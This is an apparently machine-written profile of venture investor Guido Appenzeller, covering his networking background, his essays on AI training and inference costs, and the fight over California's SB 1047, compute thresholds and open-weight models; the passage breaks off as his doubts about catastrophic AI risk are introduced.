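# Guido Appenzeller on SB 1047, compute thresholds and the cost of AI

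## Guido Appenzeller and the terms of the debate

Guido Appenzeller is a computer scientist and company founder who invests in AI infrastructure at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argues that laws should regulate the use of AI but not its development. He thinks the amount of computation used to train a model and the money spent on training it are bad ways to decide which developers a law should cover.

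Guido Appenzeller has written essays on what AI costs to train and run. His firm, a16z, fought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In May 2025, he and Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, proposed in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) that lawmakers sort companies by revenue.

### From networking to venture capital

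Appenzeller studied physics at Karlsruhe in Germany and then took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, in the research group of the networking professor Nick McKeown. His thesis was about the memory that routers use to store packets of data when a link is congested. Engineers had long sized this memory by a rule of thumb, multiplying the capacity of the link by the delay. In 2004 Appenzeller, Isaac Keslassy and McKeown used analysis and simulation to argue that much less memory would be enough. The paper is listed among Stanford University's *Most Cited Papers*, and in 2015 it won a "test of time" award from SIGCOMM, the networking conference that had published it. While still a student, Appenzeller co-founded Voltage Security, an encryption company that Hewlett-Packard later bought, and he was its chief technology officer until 2008.

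He then returned to Stanford as a consulting assistant professor and ran its Clean Slate Lab, the home of OpenFlow. At the time, companies that bought network switches were largely stuck with the maker's software. OpenFlow is a common protocol that lets a separate program, the controller, control how switches from different makers handle each kind of traffic. Engineers call the general approach software-defined networking. In *How the U.S. National Science Foundation Enabled Software-Defined Networking*, McKeown and Jennifer Rexford credit software-defined networking with shifting control of networks from a small number of equipment vendors to the networks' owners.

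Dornan (2011), in *Big Switch Bets On OpenFlow, Network Virtualization*, calls Appenzeller OpenFlow's creator and also says that he led the team that developed it. The second description is safer, because he isn't among the eight authors of the founding paper of April 2008, and his Stanford post began that June. Jain (2013), in a lecture on OpenFlow's history, dates the first full specification to 2009, when Appenzeller was at the lab.

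In March 2010 he left to co-found Big Switch Networks, which sold an OpenFlow controller, and became its chief executive. Big Switch made no switches of its own, so its business depended on an open standard that let its software control other companies' switches. Kerner (2012), in *Why OpenFlow Software Define Networking Needs to be Open Source*, reports Appenzeller's view that the field needed open protocols, open programming interfaces and open source code. Big Switch Networks (2012) had acted on this view in January 2012 by releasing Floodlight, a controller that anyone could use and modify, while it built a commercial product on top. Someone with this history could easily see freely available AI models as a way for small companies to compete with large ones.

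The same history connects him to Martin Casado, the a16z partner who became the firm's most vocal opponent of SB 1047. The two came out of the same research group, and McKeown's *PhD Students* lists Appenzeller's thesis under 2005 and Casado's under 2007. They were among the seven authors of a 2010 paper on FlowVisor, a program that let several experiments share one working network. By then each had a startup in the field. Casado's was Nicira, which VMware bought and whose technology became VMware's NSX. When Appenzeller joined VMware in October 2014, he took over the role Casado had held before being promoted. "I truly believe he can do better than I did," Casado told the trade publication CRN (*VMware Hires Another Big Name Exec For NSX Software-Defined Networking Team*, 2014). Casado now leads a16z's infrastructure team, and Appenzeller works on it.

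Between VMware and a16z, Appenzeller was chief product officer of Yubico, which makes security keys for logging in, and spent about nine months in 2021 as chief technology officer of Intel's data center business. a16z's page *Guido Appenzeller* describes him as an investor who focuses on AI, infrastructure, open source technology and silicon.

His title at a16z has changed. Stackforce's career listing, *Guido Appenzeller*, has him as special advisor from October 2022 and partner from January 2024, which matches pages from the time. The investment firm Hg introduced him as a special advisor in a September 2023 podcast. a16z billed him as a partner in May 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, in *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024), a survey of the AI market. It used the same title in August 2025 in *Dylan Patel* (Patel, Price-Wright and colleagues, 2025), a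 discussion of AI chips, but listed his colleague Erin Price-Wright as a general partner. By the autumn of 2025, a16z was calling him an "investing partner."

In Hg's podcast *LLM AI, the fourth pillar of software*, recorded before anyone had introduced SB 1047, Appenzeller described AI models as a new basic component of software, alongside processors, databases and networks, and expected nearly every program to contain one eventually. Governments have hardly regulated databases until someone builds something with them, and if models are also components, it seems natural to treat them the same way. Appenzeller likewise said lawmakers would do better by "regulating the actual applications that use these models."

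Appenzeller also cited private spaceflight as a precedent. NASA's chief technology officer had told him that when the industry took off in the early 2000s, the United States chose a learning period before writing general rules. The precedent is stricter than it sounds, because by Appenzeller's own account officials still approved each flight during that period. An equivalent for AI would require someone to approve each model.

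### The firm's stake

a16z invests in AI startups, including makers of open models such as the French company Mistral, and laws that put duties on AI developers could cover companies it partly owns. The firm's founders have made a political cause of this. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, use "Little Tech" as a name for startups and call bad government policy the greatest threat to them. Tyler Johnston, a critic of the firm, writes in Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, that it is spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy and helped to launch a $100 million political action committee. The sums on the other side of the ledger are large as well. According to Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, one of the infrastructure team's investments, in the AI company OpenRouter, returned more than fifty times its value in two years.

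In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an autumn 2025 conversation with Perault, Appenzeller says openly that he invests in AI startups and sits in on their board meetings. He describes a typical meeting as perhaps seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. The companies spend a good part of their investors' money on computing capacity, so a legal threshold based on computing or training cost directly affects what a16z's money buys.

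Casado was blunter at a conference in December 2024: "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?" (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, Fortune). He thought he should have a voice in the debate without driving it, but admitted he had been driving it over SB 1047.

A financial interest doesn't make Appenzeller's arguments wrong, but it does affect how far to trust his evidence, because many of his examples are unnamed companies he knows through a16z, and outsiders can check little about them. It is also sometimes hard to separate his views from the firm's. a16z states under its posts that they express the views of individual staff, but Appenzeller wrote the 2025 essay with Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, who says it began when he asked Appenzeller for help in answering legislators.

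### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions are good. Appenzeller and Perault divide the work into three phases.

The developer begins with pre-training. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. In 2023 Appenzeller estimated that the best models were trained on roughly three trillion tokens. After pre-training, a model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with more questions,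 since lists of questions are common on the internet.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. The developer trains the model further on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and often pays people to write them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives feedback on them. It might write several replies to the same request, which a person or a second model (a "reward model") then ranks. The training software adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to write replies like those that ranked well. For mathematics or programming, the feedback can come from automatically checking whether the answer is correct.

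Appenzeller and Perault note that pre-training was traditionally the main cost. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning. One company can carry out all three phases, but increasingly several companies divide them, and much of Appenzeller's case against thresholds depends on this division.

### What training compute counts

All of this adjusting is arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimal points. This is easy to confuse with operations per second, which engineers use to rate chips. A chip's rating is a speed, while training compute is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer.

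Two of the best-known legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the latter being a one followed by 26 zeros. Appenzeller puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about four quadrillion operations per second. At that rate, a single H100 would need nearly 800 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need about 29 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their top speed.

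Training compute doesn't include inference, which is running a finished model to get answers. Appenzeller says a model performs roughly two operations for each of its weights to produce one word. A model with 70 billion weights therefore does about 140 billion operations per word. That is tiny next to the training total, but the developer must repeat them for every word that every user receives.

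### Open models

Some companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others release open models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Appenzeller usually calls these models "open source," by analogy with software such as the Linux operating system, but the analogy is loose because a developer can publish the weights while withholding the training data and the code that produced them. In Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker distinguishes models with open weights from truly open ones.

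A startup can skip pre-training, the most expensive phase, by starting from an open model that somebody else has pre-trained. If it wants a model for lawyers, for example, it can download an open model and fine-tune it on legal texts for a fraction of the original cost. Nous Research, a small developer, has fine-tuned Meta's Llama models. A company can also use distillation, in which it trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

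A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a user or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, it can't do either to copies on other people's machines, which worries the people who want rules for developers.

### Why a law would draw a line

A law that requires safety tests, audits or reports has to specify who must carry them out. The simplest way is to set a threshold and apply the duties only to developers above it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk."

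*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lays out the reasoning for counting training operations, which is that models grow more capable as developers train them with more data, weights and computing, and that some of the new capabilities could be catastrophic if nobody guards against them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that regulators can quantify training compute, outsiders can verify it, and it is available before there is a finished model to test. They treat a high figure as a reason to look more closely at a model, not as proof that the model is dangerous. The news site Transformer, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, defends thresholds as the best available way to keep the burden of regulation down.

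Legislators kept telling Perault that their bills weren't aimed at small companies and asking how to exempt such companies. So his essay with Appenzeller judges each threshold by whether it separates startups from large companies, whereas Heim and Koessler want to know whether it identifies the models that deserve scrutiny.

The two tests often give the same result, because most companies that train very large models are themselves large. They differ for a company like the one Appenzeller describes, with seven employees and enough investors' money to train a model near the frontier. Anyone worried about what the model can do will want that company regulated, but Appenzeller wants it exempt because seven engineers can't write impact reports and still keep up with Google.

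## His essays on what AI costs and who profits from it

### Who keeps the money

In January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) asked in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* which companies would end up with the money from generative AI. They divided the market into three layers. Applications are the products people use, such as a program that writes advertising copy. Models generate the applications' output, and an application company either pays a model maker for access or runs an open model. Infrastructure is the chips and the cloud companies that rent them out.

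After meeting dozens of founders and managers, they estimated that an average application company spent 20 to 40 percent of its revenue on inference and on fine-tuning models for particular customers. Some of this went directly to cloud companies, and the rest went to model makers, who paid about half of their own revenue to cloud companies. The three guessed that cloud companies ended up with 10 to 20 percent of all revenue in generative AI. That is probably too low by their own reasoning, because it assumes that every application company buys through a model maker, and a company that rents its own chips pays the full 20 to 40 percent to cloud companies.

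Startups that trained their own models also typically spent most of their investors' money on cloud computing, up to 80 or 90 percent in early funding rounds, and most model makers still earned little. Nvidia was perhaps the biggest winner, having reported $3.8 billion of data center chip revenue in a single quarter.

Bornstein and colleagues saw no "systemic moats" in generative AI, using investors' term for advantages that competitors can't easily copy. Applications resembled one another because they ran on similar models, and models resembled one another because developers had trained similar designs on similar data. Cloud providers rented out the same chips, and even rival chip designers used the same factories. Bornstein and colleagues thought a company could get ahead by having more money, chips or customers, but doubted that such leads would last. That is hard to reconcile with their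 claim that Nvidia had strong moats built over decades.

The claim has held up well for models. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined measure of ability. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead on that measure really has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. Customers also switch easily. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, who sees billions of dollars of business spending move between providers when a new model comes out. Bornstein had already compared growth at most AI companies to a sawtooth in the May 2024 podcast by Appenzeller and colleagues.

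Money has turned out to be a bigger advantage than they expected. In 2023 they wrote that large-scale training could cost up to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Businesses on Ramp also paid Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as they paid its main rival, OpenAI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, although Kharazian thought this advantage was shrinking. Very few companies can afford to build the leading model, even though rivals can match it within months.

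Companies still spend enormous sums on infrastructure. In 2023 the three largest clouds were spending over $100 billion a year on equipment and buildings. The largest American ones are on track to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Phillips cites. Whether they will profit from it is less clear. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that this spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

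Bornstein and colleagues had wondered what would happen to cloud companies and Nvidia once chips stopped being scarce. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, so chips are evidently still scarce. These price changes squeeze the margins of model makers, who buy computing and sell tokens.

### What it cost to train GPT-3

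a16z's *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023) is a guide for founders who have to pay for computing. The firm had seen many companies spend more than 80 percent of all the money they had raised on it. It explained this by saying that in generative AI "adding more compute directly results in a better product," which is close to the reasoning that supporters of compute thresholds use.

The guide includes a rule of thumb for estimating training compute. On top of the two operations per weight that a model needs to process a token, training takes about four more to work out how to change each weight. The total is six operations per weight for every token of training text:

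training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion weights. a16z says training it took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which by the formula corresponds to about 300 billion tokens (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23).

The firm converted operations into dollars using Nvidia's A100, the chip most developers were then using for training. In theory an A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip would need about a billion seconds for the whole run, or 280,000 hours (32 years). The firm estimated that the run would cost $560,000, so it must have assumed a rent of about $2 per chip per hour.

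Real training usually costs more than $560,000. Chips don't reach their theoretical speed in practice, partly because they have to wait for data to arrive from memory. If they average half that speed, the cost doubles to $1.12 million. Training GPT-3 also takes over a terabyte of memory, far more than one chip has, so developers spread the work across many chips, which need fast and expensive networks to exchange updated weights. The $560,000 covers only one run, and a developer will probably need several. The cloud company may also insist on a long contract. Better software can lower the cost. The other estimates a16z mentions for GPT-3 range from $500,000 to $4.6 million.

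Rents also varied between cloud companies, and in April 2023 some charged almost four times as much as others for the same A100. Two developers could perform the same number of operations and pay very different amounts, so a law that goes by training cost could treat them differently.

In 2023 a16z thought that training a top model was expensive "but within reach of a well-funded start-up." The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI (2026). Multiplying the GPT-3 cost estimate by 10,000 gives $5.6 billion. The true figure should be lower because newer chips do more work per dollar, but few startups could now raise even a fraction of that amount. a16z left open whether high costs would protect established companies from newcomers. It cited two open models, Alpaca and Stable Diffusion, as signs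 that the market could still change quickly.

The firm applies the same arithmetic to inference. It estimates that a GPT-3 request with about a thousand tokens in and a thousand out takes 350 trillion operations, or roughly one second on an A100. After about 900 million such requests, OpenAI would have used as much computing on answers as on training, so for a popular model the cost of inference can matter more than the cost of training.

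### LLMflation

In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) measured how quickly the price of inference was falling. "LLMflation" is his word for the growing number of tokens that a fixed sum of money buys. To hold ability constant, he found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. He took old prices from the Internet Archive and averaged the prices of input and output tokens where they differed. He limited the search to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and to Meta's Llama models, as sold by hosting companies.

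When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at $0.06. The price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year.

He then did the same for a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach, in March 2023. Over the next 20 months, the price fell about 62-fold, or roughly twelvefold a year, compounded.

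Appenzeller calls this a fall in cost, but he measured prices, which also depend on the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI's price records show that the price of GPT-3 dropped from $60 to $20 in September 2022, though the model did not change.

He also says that, at such low prices, it would cost about $2 for a model to process every word spoken by someone who talked ten hours a day for a year, and under $1 to process the Linux kernel, about 40 million lines of code. The Linux figure must be a mistake, because at $0.06 per million tokens a dollar buys fewer than 17 million tokens, less than half a token per line. At ten tokens a line, the kernel would cost about $24, which is still very cheap.

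Appenzeller gives six causes for the decline:

- Chips improved, so the same operations cost less.
- Developers began to store weights less precisely, a technique called quantization. He expected a move from 16 bits per weight to 4, which would make inference at least four times as fast.
- Better software reduced both the number of operations and the amount of data that chips have to fetch from memory.
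- Models shrank. By 2024 a model with one billion weights could beat a 175-billion-weight model from three years earlier. This alone cuts the work per token 175-fold. Developers managed it largely by training small models on far more text than researchers had once thought optimal, so they spent more on training in order to spend less on each answer.
- Developers got better at the training that follows pre-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.
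- Anyone can host an open model, so hosting companies compete on price and profit margins fall.

He acknowledged weaknesses in his method. Contamination, where a model is trained on the exam's own questions by accident or on purpose, could let a small model score 42 without being as capable as GPT-3. Some of the scores he used came from tests in which the model first saw worked examples, and he may have missed cheaper models. He also thought the decline in prices might slow, since it was unclear how much further quantization could go. Even so, he wrote that there was "no question" that prices were falling about tenfold a year.

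### How well the tenfold figure has held up

Epoch AI did a similar study with six tests instead of one. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. By that standard, Appenzeller's estimate was conservative.

The highest numbers come from short periods, though. Epoch AI reports that the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, on a test of PhD-level science questions fell 400-fold per year. That rate is based on four models released within eight months, during which the price fell 33-fold, from $6.00 to $0.18 per million tokens. The 400-fold figure comes from projecting the trend over a full year.

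Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. These models use so many tokens that their price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. In February 2026, Epoch AI conceded in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the omission made the earlier study poor evidence, and that contamination had probably affected the study unusually badly. Its new estimate was a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

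Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) cite Appenzeller's essay in *The Price of Progress*. To account for the long answers that reasoning models produce, they calculated the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. They had too little data on software engineering to be sure that costs fell there at all. On the science test, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest only 1.7-fold. So the price of the kind of modest ability behind Appenzeller's headline figure may have little further to fall.

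In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. He matched 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 with a scale of model ability. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 60 percent, whereas a tenfold fall would be 90 percent. Some of the gap probably comes from the method, since Appenzeller follows only the cheapest model that passes the bar and most models on sale aren't the cheapest. But Zhu's results also support the worry about contamination. When he removed six possibly contaminated reference points, the estimated decline shrank substantially in two versions of the calculation. He couldn't establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price of a completed task.

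The prices of the cheapest models therefore seem to have fallen roughly tenfold a year until late 2024. Since then, a buyer who always looks for the best value may still have seen prices fall at close to that rate, but typical prices have fallen far more slowly.

The newest figures track the average price customers pay across all models. By October 2026 an index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54 percent from its May peak of $2.07 per million tokens, Phillips reports, and Ramp's index had fallen 48 percent from its February peak of $1.22. These indexes also fall when customers switch to weaker models or reuse text that the provider has already processed and charges less for, so they can't confirm a tenfold rate of decline for a fixed level of ability.

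They do fit competition, the last of Appenzeller's six causes. Chip rents were rising, so they can't explain the drop. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, making it cheaper than some Chinese open models, and Anthropic canceled an announced price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Yet Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used open or Chinese models. Open models may be holding prices down even for companies that never use them.

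### Why bills can rise while prices fall

A customer's bill is the number of requests, times the tokens per request, times the price per token. Appenzeller tracked only the price per token, and only for a fixed level of ability. If the price falls tenfold but a new reasoning model uses a hundred times as many tokens to give a slightly better answer, the answer costs ten times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found this happening at the top of the market, where the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

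The best models haven't become reliably cheaper per token either. Appenzeller himself noted that o1, OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. In 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5 at $50, twice as much as Opus 5, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Google scheduled the output price of two Gemini 4 models to double to $20 on December 1, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* that, across the market, the price of economy models halves about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend.

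Price per token can also make progress look slower than it is. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold, even though each token had become more expensive.

People also use more AI as it gets cheaper, and for a long time this pushed total spending up. But in August and September 2026, AI spending by businesses that use Ramp stayed flat even as their token use kept rising. The heaviest spenders cut back, and companies began to steer employees toward mid-priced models. "You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done," Kharazian told Phillips.

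The trend Appenzeller described benefits startups whose products work well on a cheap model. A startup that needs the best model available may face rising costs, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that if those costs keep rising, access to the best models could be limited to customers with large budgets.

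## SB 1047, open models and how dangerous AI is

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill would have made developers test the largest AI models before releasing them, according to Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a law firm's summary. It aimed to prevent "critical harms." Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples.

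The first version of SB 1047 covered any model whose training took at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. It also covered models below that threshold if they matched the larger ones on standard tests or had the same "general capability." Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* warned that this provision could eventually apply to many startups' models. The worry was reasonable, because small models catch up with older large ones, as Appenzeller's essay on falling prices showed.

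In May, Wiener (2024) said he was exploring changes to protect startups and academics, and he soon narrowed which models the bill covered. A model now had to both reach 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation, so cheaper computing would have exempted some models. Scaling up a16z's 2023 estimate for GPT-3 gives about $178 million for 10^26 operations. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could train a model of that size for $89 million and have no duties under the bill.

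SB 1047 set a lower compute threshold for fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model would take on duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, lawmakers amended the bill so that these duties would apply only if the fine-tuning also cost at least $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to set up cybersecurity protections, write a safety plan with testing procedures, and make sure it could shut the model down. It also had to review the plan every year, hire an outside auditor and sign a statement about the harm the model might cause. In the July version, the attorney general could seek a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power.

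The legislature passed the bill on August 29, as Mozilla (2024) notes. By then lawmakers had softened it by dropping the criminal penalties and the new state agency that would have overseen developers. They had also changed the standard developers had to meet in preventing critical harms from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care."

### a16z's objections and Wiener's replies

On July 1, Wiener wrote to a16z and to Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new startups, to correct what he considered false claims about the bill (*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener, 2024). Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, answered on August 2 (a16z, 2024). Both men were arguing about the July text, and the August amendments settled several of their disputes.

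Wiener argued that the bill exempted startups because few could spend $100 million on training a model. a16z replied that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed this threshold." As evidence, it said that several companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training. This doesn't show that they exceeded the threshold, which applied to the cost of a single model, because a startup may spread its money over several models and failed attempts. To be covered, a model also had to reach 10^26 operations, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had done so.

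The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning. The July text set no minimum cost for it, and set no threshold at all for some other modified copies of a covered model. But the compute threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 operations, about 95 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which would cost about $53 million at a16z's 2023 rate. Few startups would have reached that threshold by adapting a model for lawyers or doctors, and the August amendment exempted any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million.

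a16z also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, one of them Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That comparison was misplaced, because the figure applied only to the fine-tuning of a covered model. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, well under half of 10^26, so a startup could have built on it without any duties under the bill. A successor might have been different. At the growth rate a16z cited, 4.1-fold a year, the next such model would cross 10^26 in about eight months.

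The dispute over criminal penalties was about the signed statement, which the July text required under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. a16z had said only that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases." Wiener replied that perjury means lying under oath, so an honest but wrong prediction wouldn't count. a16z largely accepted this, but objected that executives would be swearing to guesses about how much harm a model might do, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. In August, lawmakers replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones, according to a press release quoted in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*.

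The two sides also disagreed about whether a company could escape the bill by leaving California. Wiener said it couldn't, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. a16z thought state law wouldn't reach that far, and expected developers to move. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote in *Open Letter*, a petition to the governor, that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state. If Wiener was right, moving would have helped only a company willing to give up its Californian business.

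Open models were the hardest problem. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines, so requiring this would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Wiener said the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. a16z thought the limit in the July text protected modified copies but not the original model. Later sources support Wiener's reading. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer," and a California State Assembly committee assured people that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

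The fear of liability remained. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that open-source developers worried about answering for customers whose actions they couldn't control. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, startups cared because those that couldn't afford to train their own models would have nothing to build on if companies like Meta stopped publishing weights. A company that publishes its weights has to judge in advance what strangers might do with them, including strangers who remove the safeguards. Wiener wanted developers to make that judgment, but having to make it also gives a cautious company a good reason to keep its weights private.

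a16z considered the whole bill unnecessary, because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers, but they don't make a developer check beforehand whether its model would help one.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, Meta, OpenAI and Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi had opposed it, while Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety had supported it. Newsom praised the bill's goals but thought it lacked an empirical analysis of AI systems. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it," as Fortune (2024) reported. He asked for a future bill on AI used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive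 data.

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation behind a model or on the system's actual risks. Appenzeller and Perault took up much the same question eight months later. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the message at length in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He thought the governor had misjudged what was mainly a transparency and accountability bill. The complaint about basic functions is weak, because the bill would have required developers to test a covered model for the worst it might enable, even if most customers used it to summarize emails.

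Newsom didn't object to California acting alone, and he still supported rules for developers. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the law creates a way to report safety incidents and protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

### Appenzeller's part in the fight

Appenzeller made no known public statement about SB 1047 in 2024. Ramaswamy alone signed the firm's letter. Three people from a16z are among the 228 signatories of *Open Letter*, but Appenzeller isn't one of them. He may have commented on social media or in a podcast, but his colleagues made the firm's public case. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, for instance, Midha predicted that most startups would have to leave and proposed regulating high-risk applications and malicious users.

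The second of these ideas is close to what Appenzeller said about regulating applications in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so he probably opposed the bill. When he did mention it, in his autumn 2025 conversation with Perault for a16z, he noted only that a California draft had once used a compute threshold.

### His defense of open models

In that conversation, Appenzeller said that the large labs train their models from scratch, but that the average startup in a16z's portfolio with its own model builds it from an existing one. Outsiders can't check this for companies he doesn't name, but people with no connection to a16z described the same dependence in 2024. Cole Roberts, who runs the healthcare AI company Tulip Trials, wrote in the petition that the company couldn't do its work without open models. Roberts was campaigning against the bill, but the claim is plausible for any company that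 can't pay for pre-training.

Appenzeller also said that American work on open models had slowed, partly because companies feared lawsuits over a release. He gave no example, and there is little evidence for this. California never enacted SB 1047, and OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, its first open language models since 2019. Cost would explain any slowdown at least as well, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason not to give it away. The effect of European rules is easier to document. Appenzeller mentioned open models whose licenses exclude the European Union, and a16z had pointed out in 2024 that Meta was withholding a Llama model from the EU because of regulation.

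His third argument was that anyone can get strong open models from abroad, especially from China, so restricting American ones mostly hurts American companies. "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules," he told Perault. The argument is convincing for any ability that a foreign open model already has, because stopping Meta from publishing an equally capable model does little good if a terrorist can download one from China.

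SB 1047 was about future models more capable than any then available, and at first such models have no foreign equivalent. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's measure, a rule that kept a dangerous new ability out of circulation might delay its spread by months. Even that short delay could give software companies time to fix the flaws a new model can find. Other duties in the bill would have been useful whatever China published, because a developer benefits from protecting its systems against hackers and from finding out before release whether its model is dangerous.

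The remark about bad guys applies equally to the laws on harmful use that Appenzeller prefers, since criminals break those too. His best example is the law against child pornography, which applies whatever tool is used. He said that nearly every image-generation site filters its output for that reason. The sites can do this because they run the models themselves. Someone who downloads an open image model can run it without a filter, and the law can only punish that person afterward. That may be the best available answer to an illegal image, but it is much less satisfactory for a biological weapon. The case for leaving open models alone therefore depends heavily on whether models can help with anything that serious.

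### His doubts about catastrophic risk

Appenzeller told Perault that he doubted they could. He complained that people who talk about AI safety have "no clear threat model," meaning no agreed account of who would cause what harm, and how. He then discussed two of the dangers he had heard about.

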